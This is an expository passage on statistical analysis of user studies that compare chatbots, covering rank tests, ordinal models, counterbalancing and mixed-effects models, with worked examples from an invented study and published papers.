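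Simulations by Tsandilas and Casiez support this. They generated ratings with 5, 7 or 11 levels by cutting a continuous opinion into categories, with either equal or randomly spaced steps. In each simulated study, 10, 20 or 30 people experienced every condition, and each setting was simulated 5,000 times. Ordinary ANOVA had a false positive rate close to 5% in all of these settings when it tested the average effect of a factor. But when the steps were uneven and opinions varied more in some conditions than in others, ANOVA often found differences between conditions whose average opinions were equal.

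The stronger argument against t-tests is that they can miss real differences. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) simulated human evaluations of generated text and found that models designed for ordinal ratings were better at detecting small differences between systems, especially when ratings varied a lot. A t-test on 24 people's ratings is therefore unlikely to produce many extra false positives if the chatbots' ratings are similarly spread, but it may reduce the study's already limited power.

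### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The usual alternative to a paired t-test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. To see how it works, suppose that the 24 participants gave whole-number ratings, and that B's rating minus D's came out as follows:

| B's rating minus D's | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The mean is still 0.50, and the standard deviation is 1.29 instead of 1.30. A paired t-test gives t = 1.91 and p = .070.

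The Wilcoxon test drops the three zeros and ranks the other 21 differences by size, ignoring their signs. The fifteen differences of one point share ranks 1 to 15, so each gets their average, 8. The five differences of two points each get 18, and the difference of three points gets 21. The ranks in favour of B add up to (9 × 8) + (4 × 18) + 21 = 165, and those in favour of D to (6 × 8) + 18 = 66.

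If the differences are symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to count for either chatbot, so both sums should be about 115.5. The standard deviation of each sum is 27.5, so B's total is 1.80 standard deviations above its expected value. This gives p = .072, almost the same as the t-test's result.

Like the sign-flipping test, the Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are symmetric. It tests whether the median difference is zero, as textbooks often describe it, only if this assumption holds. Otherwise, the result can be significant even when the average difference is zero.

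Ratings also produce many ties. The 21 non-zero differences in the example come in only three sizes, so ranking them adds little information. Printed tables of exact p-values assume no ties, and statistics programs handle zeros differently. Ranking the zeros along with the other differences before dropping them raises the p-value from .072 to .077. A paper should therefore name the program and the method for zeros.

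Syiem and Velloso point out that the Wilcoxon test also treats ratings as distances, because it subtracts one rating from the other and then ranks the differences. Suppose one person rates B 7 and D 6, while another rates B 4 and D 2. The differences are 1 and 2, so the second gets the higher rank. If the top category were labelled 9 instead of 7, the first difference would be 3 and would get the higher rank, even though both people had chosen the same categories.

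The sign test avoids this problem by counting only how many people preferred each chatbot. In the example, 14 people preferred B and 7 preferred D, which gives p = .19. The p-value is much higher because the test ignores how strong each preference was.

### Friedman's test and the Nemenyi follow-up

Friedman's test is an overall test that, like the sign test, uses only the order of each person's ratings. Each participant's four ratings become ranks from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), with ties sharing the average rank. If R_j is the average rank of chatbot j over N participants and there are k chatbots, the test statistic is

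χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [sum of R_j² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

If the chatbots are equally good, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It needs a correction when there are many ties.

The means and variances of the invented study don't determine how each participant ranked the chatbots. If the deviations are bell-shaped, typical average ranks would be 3.06 for A, 2.65 for B, 2.21 for C and 2.08 for D. With these ranks, the Friedman test gives χ² = 8.59 and p = .035, compared with p = .011 for repeated-measures ANOVA.

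The Nemenyi test then compares pairs by their average ranks. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, give the difference that two systems need for significance:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

For four chatbots at the .05 level, q is 2.569, so the critical difference with 24 participants is 0.96. A and D are 0.98 apart, which just exceeds it, but the 0.85 difference between A and C is too small.

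Every average rank depends on all the chatbots in the study, so adding or removing C can change whether A and B differ significantly. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show this with five invented algorithms and 20 data sets, which play the part of participants:

| Algorithm | Accuracy on the first ten | Rank | Accuracy on the last ten | Rank | Average rank |
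|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 80 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 80 | 5 | 50 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 55 | 2 | 45 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 60 | 3 | 85 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E | 65 | 4 | 90 | 5 | 4.5 |

A and B each win on ten data sets by 30 points, so a t-test, a Wilcoxon test and a sign test all give p = 1. But the other three algorithms fall between them only when B wins, so B is four ranks ahead on its ten data sets and A is one rank ahead on the other ten. B's average rank is therefore better by 1.5. This exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4 (here with a Bonferroni correction), so the test based on average ranks gives a significant difference in favour of B.

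This could easily happen in a chatbot study that includes several weaker versions of a new chatbot. People who prefer the new chatbot will tend to rank its weaker versions next and the rival last, while people who prefer the rival will rank the new chatbot second. The weaker versions then push down the rival's average rank but not the new chatbot's.

Extra systems can also hide a real difference. In another example, Benavoli and colleagues gave B a clear advantage over A and added three algorithms that were much better than both. With 20 data sets, the sign test detected B's advantage 94% of the time, while the test based on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time. The extra algorithms left the gap between A and B unchanged but more than doubled the critical difference.

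Their remedy is to compare each pair separately with a Wilcoxon or sign test and correct the p-values, for example with Holm's method. This keeps the ratings of other chatbots out of each pair's test, but researchers must still choose between the Wilcoxon test, which still relies on distances between ratings, and the sign test, which has less power.

### The aligned rank transform

Friedman's and Wilcoxon's tests handle one factor at a time, such as the choice of chatbot. When a study varies both chatbot and task, researchers may also need to test whether the best chatbot depends on the task. The aligned rank transform (ART) is meant to do this with ranks, and the University of Washington's *ARTool* makes it easy to use.

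ART creates a separate ranking for each effect. To test the chatbots, the researcher first removes the other estimated effects from each rating, a step known as alignment:

aligned rating = rating − average for that chatbot and task + average for that chatbot − overall average

The researcher then ranks all the aligned ratings together and runs an ANOVA on the ranks.

This procedure can give wrong answers when a researcher compares particular combinations, such as A on coding tasks with B on writing tasks. Elkin, Higgins and colleagues (2021) developed a version called ART-C that aligns the data separately for such comparisons (*An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests*). They tested it on 72,000 simulated data sets with 8 to 40 observations per condition. Its average false positive rate was 5.0%, compared with 4.8% for a t-test, when one distribution with extreme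 outliers was left out. ART-C also had more power than a t-test on skewed data and the same power on bell-shaped data.

But Elkin and colleagues validated ART-C on continuous measurements, not ratings, and measured its false positive rates in studies where no factor had an effect. Tsandilas and Casiez tested ART on ratings, and on studies where one factor had a real effect and another had none. ART produced too many false positives on 5-, 7- and 11-level ratings, especially with fewer levels and larger samples. A strong effect of one factor could also make the other look significant, and the same happened with ART-C on skewed data.

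Alignment causes this problem by breaking ties. Suppose many participants give a 6 to both A and D, and alignment subtracts 0.02 more from A's ratings than from D's. All of D's 6s then rank above all of A's, so a trivial difference between averages becomes a large difference in ranks. The problem is worst with yes-or-no outcomes. In simulated studies with 22 people and no real effects, ART gave false positives in about 20% to 23% of tests, compared with 4% to 6% for ordinary ANOVA.

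Tsandilas and Casiez also reanalysed an experiment by Rosso and colleagues (2023), in which 38 people rated on a 5-point scale how strongly a hand they saw felt like their own. With ART, the effect of viewing perspective was significant (p = .0016). The p-value was .20 with ordinary ANOVA and .25 with plain ranks, and an ordinal model showed no clear effect either. Tsandilas and Casiez checked 39 recent papers that cited ARTool and found that 21 had used ART on ordinal data. The median number of participants was 24.

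Tsandilas and Casiez conclude that researchers should stop using ART. The evidence supports this for ratings, since ordinary ANOVA is simpler and has fewer false positives. The criticism matters less for a study like the invented one, where the chatbot is the only factor. Alignment then subtracts the overall average from every rating, so ART amounts to ranking all 96 ratings. Plain ranks did well in the same simulations.

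### A model for ordered categories

The ordinal model that Syiem and Velloso recommend, the cumulative link mixed model, doesn't treat ratings as distances. It assumes that each participant has an opinion on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide this scale into categories. A 7-point scale has six thresholds, and the model estimates the distances between them from the data. For participant i and chatbot j,

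P(rating ≤ k) = F(τ_k − β_j − u_i)

Here τ_k is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1, β_j is how much better chatbot j is than a reference chatbot, and u_i is the participant's generosity. The generosity values follow a normal distribution whose spread the model also estimates. F turns a position on the opinion scale into a probability. If F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, β_j is measured in standard deviations of opinion.

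For example, suppose D is the reference, the top threshold is 1.0 and A is 0.8 better than D. A participant of average generosity has a 16% chance of giving D a 7 and a 42% chance of giving A a 7. For a more generous participant, with u = 0.5, the chances are 31% and 62%. A's advantage on the opinion scale is the same for both people, but its effect on their ratings depends on how close each already is to the top threshold.

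Syiem and Velloso fitted this model to data from 30 people who rated the physical demand of three exercise set-ups on an 11-point scale. Adjusting a display's height manually felt 0.76 standard deviations more demanding than automatic adjustment (p = .008). Participants' tendency to give high ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37, so people differed from one another by more than the set-ups did.

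The basic model assumes that a better chatbot shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount and that opinions vary equally for every chatbot. The invented study breaks the second assumption because people disagree more about D than about A. An extended model can estimate a separate spread for each chatbot, but it needs more data.

With 24 participants, the basic model has to estimate six thresholds, three chatbot differences and the spread of generosity from 96 ratings. Several things can go wrong:

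- If nobody uses a category, the model can't estimate the thresholds on either side of it separately. In the exercise study, the program returned only seven of the ten thresholds.
- If every participant gives A a 7, the data put no upper limit on A's advantage, and the estimate grows until the program stops or gives a warning.
- The estimated spread of generosity can fall to zero, even though people surely differ.
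- A model that also gives each participant their own preference for each chatbot may not converge, because each person rated each chatbot only once.

Researchers can merge rarely used neighbouring categories, preferably without looking at which chatbots received them, or assume equally spaced thresholds. A Bayesian version of the model can use prior information to keep estimates within a plausible range. Researchers also can't apply the model directly to an average of several questions. They would have to enter each answer separately and add an effect for each question.

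Syiem and Velloso illustrate the model's benefits less convincingly with a virtual reality study by Fitton and colleagues (2024). The original ANOVAs showed no significant effect of four training methods on any of nine workload ratings, while ordinal models showed significant differences between two methods in physical demand (p = .019) and stress (p = .037). But nine ratings with three comparisons each make 27 tests, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for that many.

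### Letting a normality check choose

Many researchers choose between a t-test and a Wilcoxon test by checking whether the data are bell-shaped, often with the Shapiro-Wilk test. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Bilingual*, a study of how students in Curaçao and Aruba switch between languages when talking to a chatbot. Each of the 42 students had two conversations with the same chatbot, one about university life and one about local culture. The outcome was the share of messages in particular languages, but chatbot studies often apply the same procedure to ratings.

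The check led to a Wilcoxon test for five of the six main comparisons and a t-test for the sixth. Among the 24 students who used Llama, Bush and colleagues compared the share of Dutch and English messages with a t-test and the share of Papiamentu/o and Spanish messages with a Wilcoxon test. These shares are nearly mirror images, since most messages that weren't in one pair of languages were in the other. The two kinds of test also required different measures of effect size, which makes the results harder to compare.

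Among the 18 students who used GPT, the average share of Papiamentu/o and Spanish rose from 2.8% to 22.4% in the conversation about culture (p = .012 before correction). The test statistic and p-value imply that only eight students changed their share, all in the same direction. The other ten differences were zero, which is a good reason to doubt that the differences are bell-shaped. Most of these students therefore didn't change their share, an important result that readers can't see from the average or the p-value alone.

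A normality check is a poor guide to whether a t-test will work. Differences between whole-number ratings are never exactly bell-shaped, so the check's result depends largely on the sample size. A non-significant result doesn't show that the data are bell-shaped, because with ten people the check will often miss a serious problem. With several hundred people, it will detect trivial departures, even though averages are then stable enough for the t-test to work well. Tsandilas and Casiez quote the psychologist Thom Baguley, who says that using a significance test for this purpose "is asking completely the wrong question", because the size of the departure is what matters.

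With four chatbots, the check might select a t-test for A against B and a Wilcoxon test for A against D, so the six corrected p-values would no longer all come from tests of the same kind of hypothesis. Choosing one test for all six pairs before seeing the ratings avoids this problem and, like an automatic rule, stops researchers from running both tests and reporting only the more favourable result. They can then run the other test as a robustness check and report both results.

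## What changes when tasks, order and repeated conversations vary?

The paired tests described so far use one rating per person for each chatbot and don't account for task or order. But participants use the four chatbots one after another, often on different tasks, and may talk to each one several times. Order and task can affect ratings, and a researcher who ignores them can mistake their effects for differences between chatbots. A researcher can also treat repeated conversations with one person as if they came from different participants.

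### Balancing the order

Ratings can drift over a session. People get better at prompting with practice, and after an hour they get tired. If everyone used the chatbots in the order A, B, C, D, then A might score higher than D only because people were fresher when they used A.

Researchers deal with this by counterbalancing, which means giving different participants different orders. With four chatbots, four orders are enough to put every chatbot in every position once. This arrangement is a Latin square:

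| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, each chatbot also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. B follows A in order 1, D in order 3 and C in order 4. Not every Latin square has this property. If each row shifted A, B, C, D along by one place, B would follow A in three of the four orders.

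The balance is exact only if the same number of people use each order, so N should be a multiple of four. With 24 participants, six use each order. But losing one or two people does little harm. Suppose 21 people finish, six with order 1 and five with each of the others, and that people rate the last chatbot half a point lower than the first. A's lead over C would be too large by 0.5/21, or about 0.02 points.

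A study of 24 people could also use each of the 24 possible orders of four chatbots once. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) drew from all 24 orders when they tested four kinds of help for people judging whether a chatbot's reply was toxic. The 232 participants completed one block with each kind of help, and their accuracy hardly changed from the first block to the last.

Counterbalancing removes drift from the average differences between chatbots, but not from each person's differences. If ratings fall by 0.2 points with each position, people will rate whichever of A and B they use first slightly higher relative to the other. This would raise the standard deviation of the A − B differences from 1.00 to about 1.05. Including position in the analysis removes most of this extra noise.

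### Why carry-over survives balancing

A chatbot can also affect the rating of the next one, which is known as carry-over. People may judge a mediocre chatbot more harshly after an excellent one, or keep using a prompting trick they learned with the previous chatbot.

Suppose people rate whichever chatbot comes right after A 0.4 points lower, and whichever comes right after D 0.4 points higher. In the square above, a quarter of the participants use D right after A, which lowers D's average by 0.1. Another quarter use A right after D, which raises A's average by 0.1. A's lead over D is then 0.2 points too large, which is a quarter of the lead in the invented study. Balancing can't fix this because no chatbot follows itself, so A's ratings are never lowered by following A, and D's are never raised by following D.

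Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found a contrast effect of this kind. Their 530 participants talked to four language models side by side and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Sometimes a technical fault made a model give an error message instead of its first reply. For each model that failed this way, participants rated the working models about 1.7 points higher. Showing all the models at once avoids the problem of order but adds a smaller effect of screen position. Participants ranked the model in the last position first 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

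Researchers can reduce contrast effects by letting people try all four chatbots briefly before they rate any of them. They can also check the results using only each participant's rating of their first chatbot, which no earlier chatbot could have affected. With 24 participants, this leaves six ratings per chatbot, so the check can reveal only a very large problem. If using one chatbot permanently changes how people use the next, it is better to have a separate group of participants use each chatbot.

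### Balancing tasks as well

If people do the same task with each chatbot, they soon know the answer. Researchers therefore often prepare one task for each chatbot, and then must make sure that no chatbot always gets the easiest task.

In *MAESTRO*, participants booked cinema tickets with two assistants, MAESTRO and a simpler baseline. Each assistant had a text version and a voice version, and participants did a different booking task with each version. Balancing both the order and the pairing of tasks with versions required a multiple of 16 participants (4 × 4). The power calculation gave a sample size of 24, so the study needed 32 to stay balanced. It recruited 36 people and analysed 33, because technical faults disrupted two sessions and the researchers excluded one person who had failed all four tasks. The final sample was therefore slightly unbalanced, but the arithmetic above suggests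 that this should matter little.

The paper's schedule for its first four participants shows what a Latin square can leave unbalanced. Each version appears once in each position, but all four people did the first task with the baseline's text version, so these four rows alone can't separate the effect of the task from that of the version. They also switched between the baseline and MAESTRO at every step, so any contrast between the two assistants could have affected every rating after the first.

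Before each main task in the study, participants did a warm-up task with the same version, and the analysis excluded these warm-ups. This is a sensible way to reduce practice effects, though it lengthens the session.

### Why 120 conversations are not 120 participants

Suppose that the 24 people in the invented study had talked to each chatbot five times and rated every conversation. Subtracting D's ratings from B's would give 120 differences, but we shouldn't run a t-test on them as if they were independent, because each person contributes five. Someone who dislikes D's style will probably mark it down all five times, so we learn more about that person but nothing about anyone else.

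With repeated conversations, researchers can separate lasting taste from the luck of a single conversation. If that luck adds a variance of 0.4 to every rating, for example, lasting taste accounts for the rest of each chatbot's deviation variance: 0.1 for A and B, 0.5 for C and 0.8 for D.

The 120 differences between B and D contain about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the standard error of their average is 0.21 points. Treating them as independent would give √(1.7/120), or 0.12 points. For B's observed lead of half a point, the correct standard error gives t = 2.38 and p = .026, while the wrong one gives t = 4.2 and p < .001. If B and D were equally good, a test that treated all 120 differences as independent would give a false positive in more than a quarter of studies.

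The simplest correct analysis is to average each person's five ratings of B and five ratings of D, and then run a paired t-test on the 24 differences between those averages.

### How much do repeated conversations help?

More conversations do make each person's average more reliable. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, describes the usual model for this question in reaction time experiments. It separates how much the true effect varies between people from how much one person's results vary between trials. Applied to chatbots, with n conversations per chatbot and N participants, it gives

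variance of the mean difference = (between-person variance of the difference + 2 × conversation variance / n) / N

The 2 appears because both chatbots' averages include random variation between conversations. For B and D, the between-person variance of the difference is 0.1 + 0.8, or 0.9. With one conversation per chatbot, the variance of the mean difference is (0.9 + 0.8)/24, or 0.071. With three it is (0.9 + 0.27)/24, or 0.049, and with ten it is (0.9 + 0.08)/24, or 0.041. Adding more conversations can't bring it below 0.9/24, or 0.038, because only the conversation variance shrinks as n grows.

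The table shows the resulting standard errors, in points, and the smallest true gap that a paired t-test with 24 participants detects with 80% power at the .05 level.

| Conversations per chatbot | Standard error, A − B | Smallest gap, A − B | Standard error, B − D | Smallest gap, B − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
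| Unlimited | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

Repeated conversations help much more with A and B, because people largely agree about those two and most of the noise is chance variation between conversations. People disagree about D, so even an unlimited number of conversations with the same 24 people wouldn't give 80% power to detect a half-point gap between B and D. Adding 15 participants would give that power if everyone had three conversations with each chatbot.

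Under this model, spreading a fixed total number of conversations over more people always reduces the standard error. If 120 people each talk to B and D once, the standard error of B's lead is 0.12, compared with 0.21 if 24 people talk to each chatbot five times. But recruiting and training 96 more people costs a lot more, so two or three conversations per person with each chatbot can be a good compromise.

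The model assumes that nothing changes with practice, which Miller tested by drawing artificial studies from eight large sets of reaction times. For 14 of 19 effects, having more people with fewer trials each gave more power, and the opposite was true for only one. But some effects changed considerably during the session. People respond faster to words than to non-words, and this difference fell by about half over 100 trials. People also respond faster to a word that follows a related one, but this effect was close to zero at first and took 10 to 20 trials to reach its full size. A preference between chatbots could also change in either direction. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes by the fifth conversation, and its memory of earlier conversations can't help until the second. If people will use the chatbot for months, a study of single conversations may precisely measure a preference that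 differs from the one they will have after months of use.

Having more conversations with each chatbot also raises d_z, because averaging over them reduces the standard deviation of the differences. If B's true lead over D is half a point, d_z is 0.38 with one conversation per chatbot and 0.51 with ten. In data from 1,020 people reported by Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, the same difference in reaction times had a standardised effect of 0.19 when each person's average covered 20 words and 0.87 when it covered 420. A researcher who plans a study around a published d_z therefore needs to know how many conversations each person had with each chatbot.

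### Results that hold for other tasks

The choice of tasks also limits what a comparison can show. If 24 people use A and B to plan a holiday, write a complaint, summarise an article and fix a spreadsheet, a significant lead for A shows that other people would probably prefer A on those four tasks. It doesn't show that they would prefer A on other tasks, because the study sampled only four.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about words in 1973. Experimenters routinely tested whether their results would hold for new participants, but not whether they would hold for new words, and then drew conclusions about language in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument in 2012 to the photographs, names and stories that social psychologists show to participants.

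Suppose A's average lead over B is larger on some tasks than on others, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across all the tasks people might do. Using four tasks adds 0.4²/4, or 0.04, to the variance of the mean difference. The 24 participants contribute about the same amount (1.00/24, with one conversation each), so the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.29. Recruiting more people reduces only the participants' share, so with four tasks the standard error can't fall below 0.20.

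Brysbaert and Stevens likewise point out that an experiment with fewer words needs many more participants to reach adequate power, and that with too few words, no number of participants is enough. In their data, an experiment with 40 people and 40 words had only 41% power to detect a difference of 16 milliseconds.

A study can include more tasks by letting participants choose their own. Kirk and colleagues gave participants only a broad instruction, such as to talk about something controversial, and each person wrote the opening message. All four models replied to that message, so the comparison was fair within each trial, and the study covered about 2,100 different openings. With this design, differences between individual tasks average out as more people take part, as chance differences between conversations do. The study still covered only four broad subjects.

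### The same prompt, a different reply

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce replies of different quality. How much this matters depends on whether participants see different replies. Suppose the quality of a chatbot's replies to one prompt has a variance of 0.3. If the chatbot writes a new reply for each of 24 people, the variation in quality adds 0.3/24, or 0.0125, to the variance of its average rating. If the researcher saves one reply and shows it to all 24, it adds the full 0.3, because everyone rates the same reply.

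Using saved replies still makes sense when fresh ones could be harmful. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied advice for people whose partners had used technology to monitor, harass or control them. They put 45 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors of abuse, Aimee and Ruth, and collected one reply per chatbot to each question, 180 in total. Each of 114 survivors then rated five replies on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be, giving 570 ratings.

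The researchers first compared the four chatbots with a one-way ANOVA and Tukey's test, which treat each of the 570 ratings as coming from a different person and a different question. Ruth scored significantly lower on confidence than the other three. They then used a mixed-effects model to allow for differences between questions. Ruth still scored significantly lower than Aimee (p < .001) and Claude (p < .005), but the p-value for Ruth against GPT-4o rose from below .05 to .057.

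This small change shows that the evidence for a difference between Ruth and GPT-4o was weak to begin with. Even the second analysis leaves out some of the structure in the data. The paper doesn't mention an effect for participants, although each gave five ratings, or for individual replies, although three or four people rated each one. A participant effect could make the evidence look stronger by accounting for some people rating more generously than others. A reply effect would probably make it look weaker, because the analysis would then account for the study having only 45 replies per chatbot.

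### Writing out a mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model can account for participants, tasks and repeated conversations in one analysis. For chatbot j, participant i and task t, a full version is

rating = β_j + position + u_i + v_ij + w_t + x_jt + e

The terms are:

- β_j is chatbot j's average, and "position" is the effect of being used first, second, third or fourth. These are fixed effects, which the model estimates individually.
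- u_i is the participant's general tendency to rate high or low.
- v_ij is the participant's lasting taste for or against this chatbot.
- w_t is how high ratings are for this task, whichever chatbot people use.
- x_jt is how much better or worse this chatbot does on this task than the other terms predict.
- e is what remains, such as the luck of one conversation.

The model treats u, v, w and x as random effects drawn from bell-shaped distributions, and estimates how widely each one varies. This lets the conclusions extend to other people and other tasks. Statisticians usually call u and w random intercepts, and v and x random slopes.

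Before collecting data, Guo and colleagues specified a model of this kind, adapted for right-or-wrong answers. It had fixed effects for the type of help and the block, an intercept and slopes that varied by participant, and an intercept that varied by the conversation judged. People were right 60.9% of the time with hints from COMPLLLM, a language model trained to point out what an earlier judgement had missed, and 49.8% of the time without hints.

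The model included a slope for people, which let the benefit of the hints vary from person to person. On the model's scale (log-odds), the hints improved accuracy by 0.45 on average, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.46 between people. If the benefits followed a bell curve, about one person in six would do worse with the hints than without them. The model had no slope for conversations, so it let some conversations be harder than others but did not let the hints help more with some than with others.

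### Which random slopes to include

Many papers include only a participant intercept. *MAESTRO* did this, with no effect for tasks. It found that people's bookings met more of their stated requirements with MAESTRO, but the result was barely significant (p = .047), and allowing for another source of variation could easily have changed that.

A per-participant intercept alone doesn't solve the problem of repeated conversations. It accounts for how generously a person rates chatbots overall, as pairing already does, but a person's lasting preference for some chatbots over others requires a per-participant slope. In the invented study with five conversations per chatbot, a model with only the intercept would give B's lead over D a standard error of 0.11 points, about half the correct 0.21. With one conversation per chatbot, the same model is equivalent to repeated-measures ANOVA with a pooled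 error term and has the same problem with unequal variances.

Kirk and colleagues also used only a participant intercept for their ratings, although each person rated every model in four conversations. They compared an ordinary model with one tuned on many people's preferences and one tuned on each participant's own. The personally tuned model scored 1.46 points higher than the one tuned on many people's preferences, with a standard error of about 0.67 (p ≈ .03). If people's lasting preference between these two models varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is modest on a 100-point scale, the standard error would be about 0.77 and the p-value about .06. The tuned models' leads of 4 to 6 points over the ordinary model would still be clear.

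Their intervals for how often each model beat the others avoid this problem. The researchers drew 530 participants at random from the original 530, allowing repeats and keeping each person's rankings together, then recalculated the win rates. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to set the interval. Because this method, called a bootstrap, resamples participants, the sample size is 530 people rather than about 2,100 rankings. It is less reliable with 24 people, because the intervals are about 7% too narrow. For B's lead over D in the original invented study, it would give roughly −0.01 to 1.01, compared with −0.05 to 1.05 from the t-test.

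Statisticians disagree about how many slopes to include. Barr and colleagues argued in 2013 for including every slope the design allows, because leaving one out can produce many false positives. Matuschek and colleagues replied in 2017 that this reduces power when the slopes hardly vary, and recommended keeping only those the data support.

There is a strong case for including participant slopes in a small chatbot study, because people's tastes in chatbots surely differ and 24 people are too few to show that a slope's variance is negligible. Matuschek and colleagues' advice makes more sense for finer details, such as whether a person's taste for A is correlated with their taste for B, because estimating all these correlations with 24 people often makes the program fail or give a warning.

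Task slopes are harder to estimate, because four tasks give very little information about how much tasks in general vary. With so few, researchers should usually treat the tasks as fixed and claim only that the results hold for those four. To generalize to other tasks, they should use a dozen or more, even if each person does only some of them.

### Degrees of freedom in small samples

Some programs calculate p-values for mixed-effects models as if the sample were very large, comparing t with 1.96 instead of 2.07. For B's lead over D with five conversations each (t = 2.38), this gives p = .017 instead of .026.

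The difference is much greater for tasks. If the main uncertainty comes from four tasks, there are only about 3 degrees of freedom, and t has to exceed 3.18. The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods estimate suitable degrees of freedom from the data, and Kenward-Roger also corrects the standard error, but neither can make a variance estimated from four tasks reliable. Researchers should use one of these methods and name it in the paper.

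### Missing ratings and failed conversations

Participants sometimes leave early, skip a question or lose a conversation to a technical fault. A paired t-test of A and D drops anyone who lacks either rating, and repeated-measures ANOVA usually drops anyone who lacks any of the four. A mixed-effects model keeps the ratings those participants did give.

A mixed-effects model can still give the wrong answer if ratings are missing because of what they would have been. Suppose that three participants in the invented study found D so frustrating that they quit before rating it, and would have given it a 2. D's average would rise from 4.80 to 5.20, above C's 4.95. The model would use those participants' other ratings to adjust for how generous they were, but it couldn't correct for their dislike of D in particular. A paper should therefore report how many ratings are missing for each chatbot and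 why.

How researchers handle failed conversations can also change the result of a close comparison. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, about 6.7% of conversations contained an error message, and the model tuned on everyone's preferences had more server faults than the others. An error in the first reply lowered a rating by about 56 points. The researchers tried six ways of handling these conversations, and their main conclusions held each time.

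The comparison between the two tuned models was much less stable. Subtracting their published estimates gives the personally tuned model a lead of 4.0 points with every conversation included, 1.5 with the researchers' preferred adjustment for errors, and 0.4 if the analysis drops everyone who had any error. Most of the 4.0 therefore reflects server faults, which are weak evidence about whether personal tuning works. But a company choosing between two finished products would have good reason to avoid one that failed often, and removing the failures would hide that difference. Researchers should decide before they see the ratings whether they are testing personal tuning or comparing finished products.
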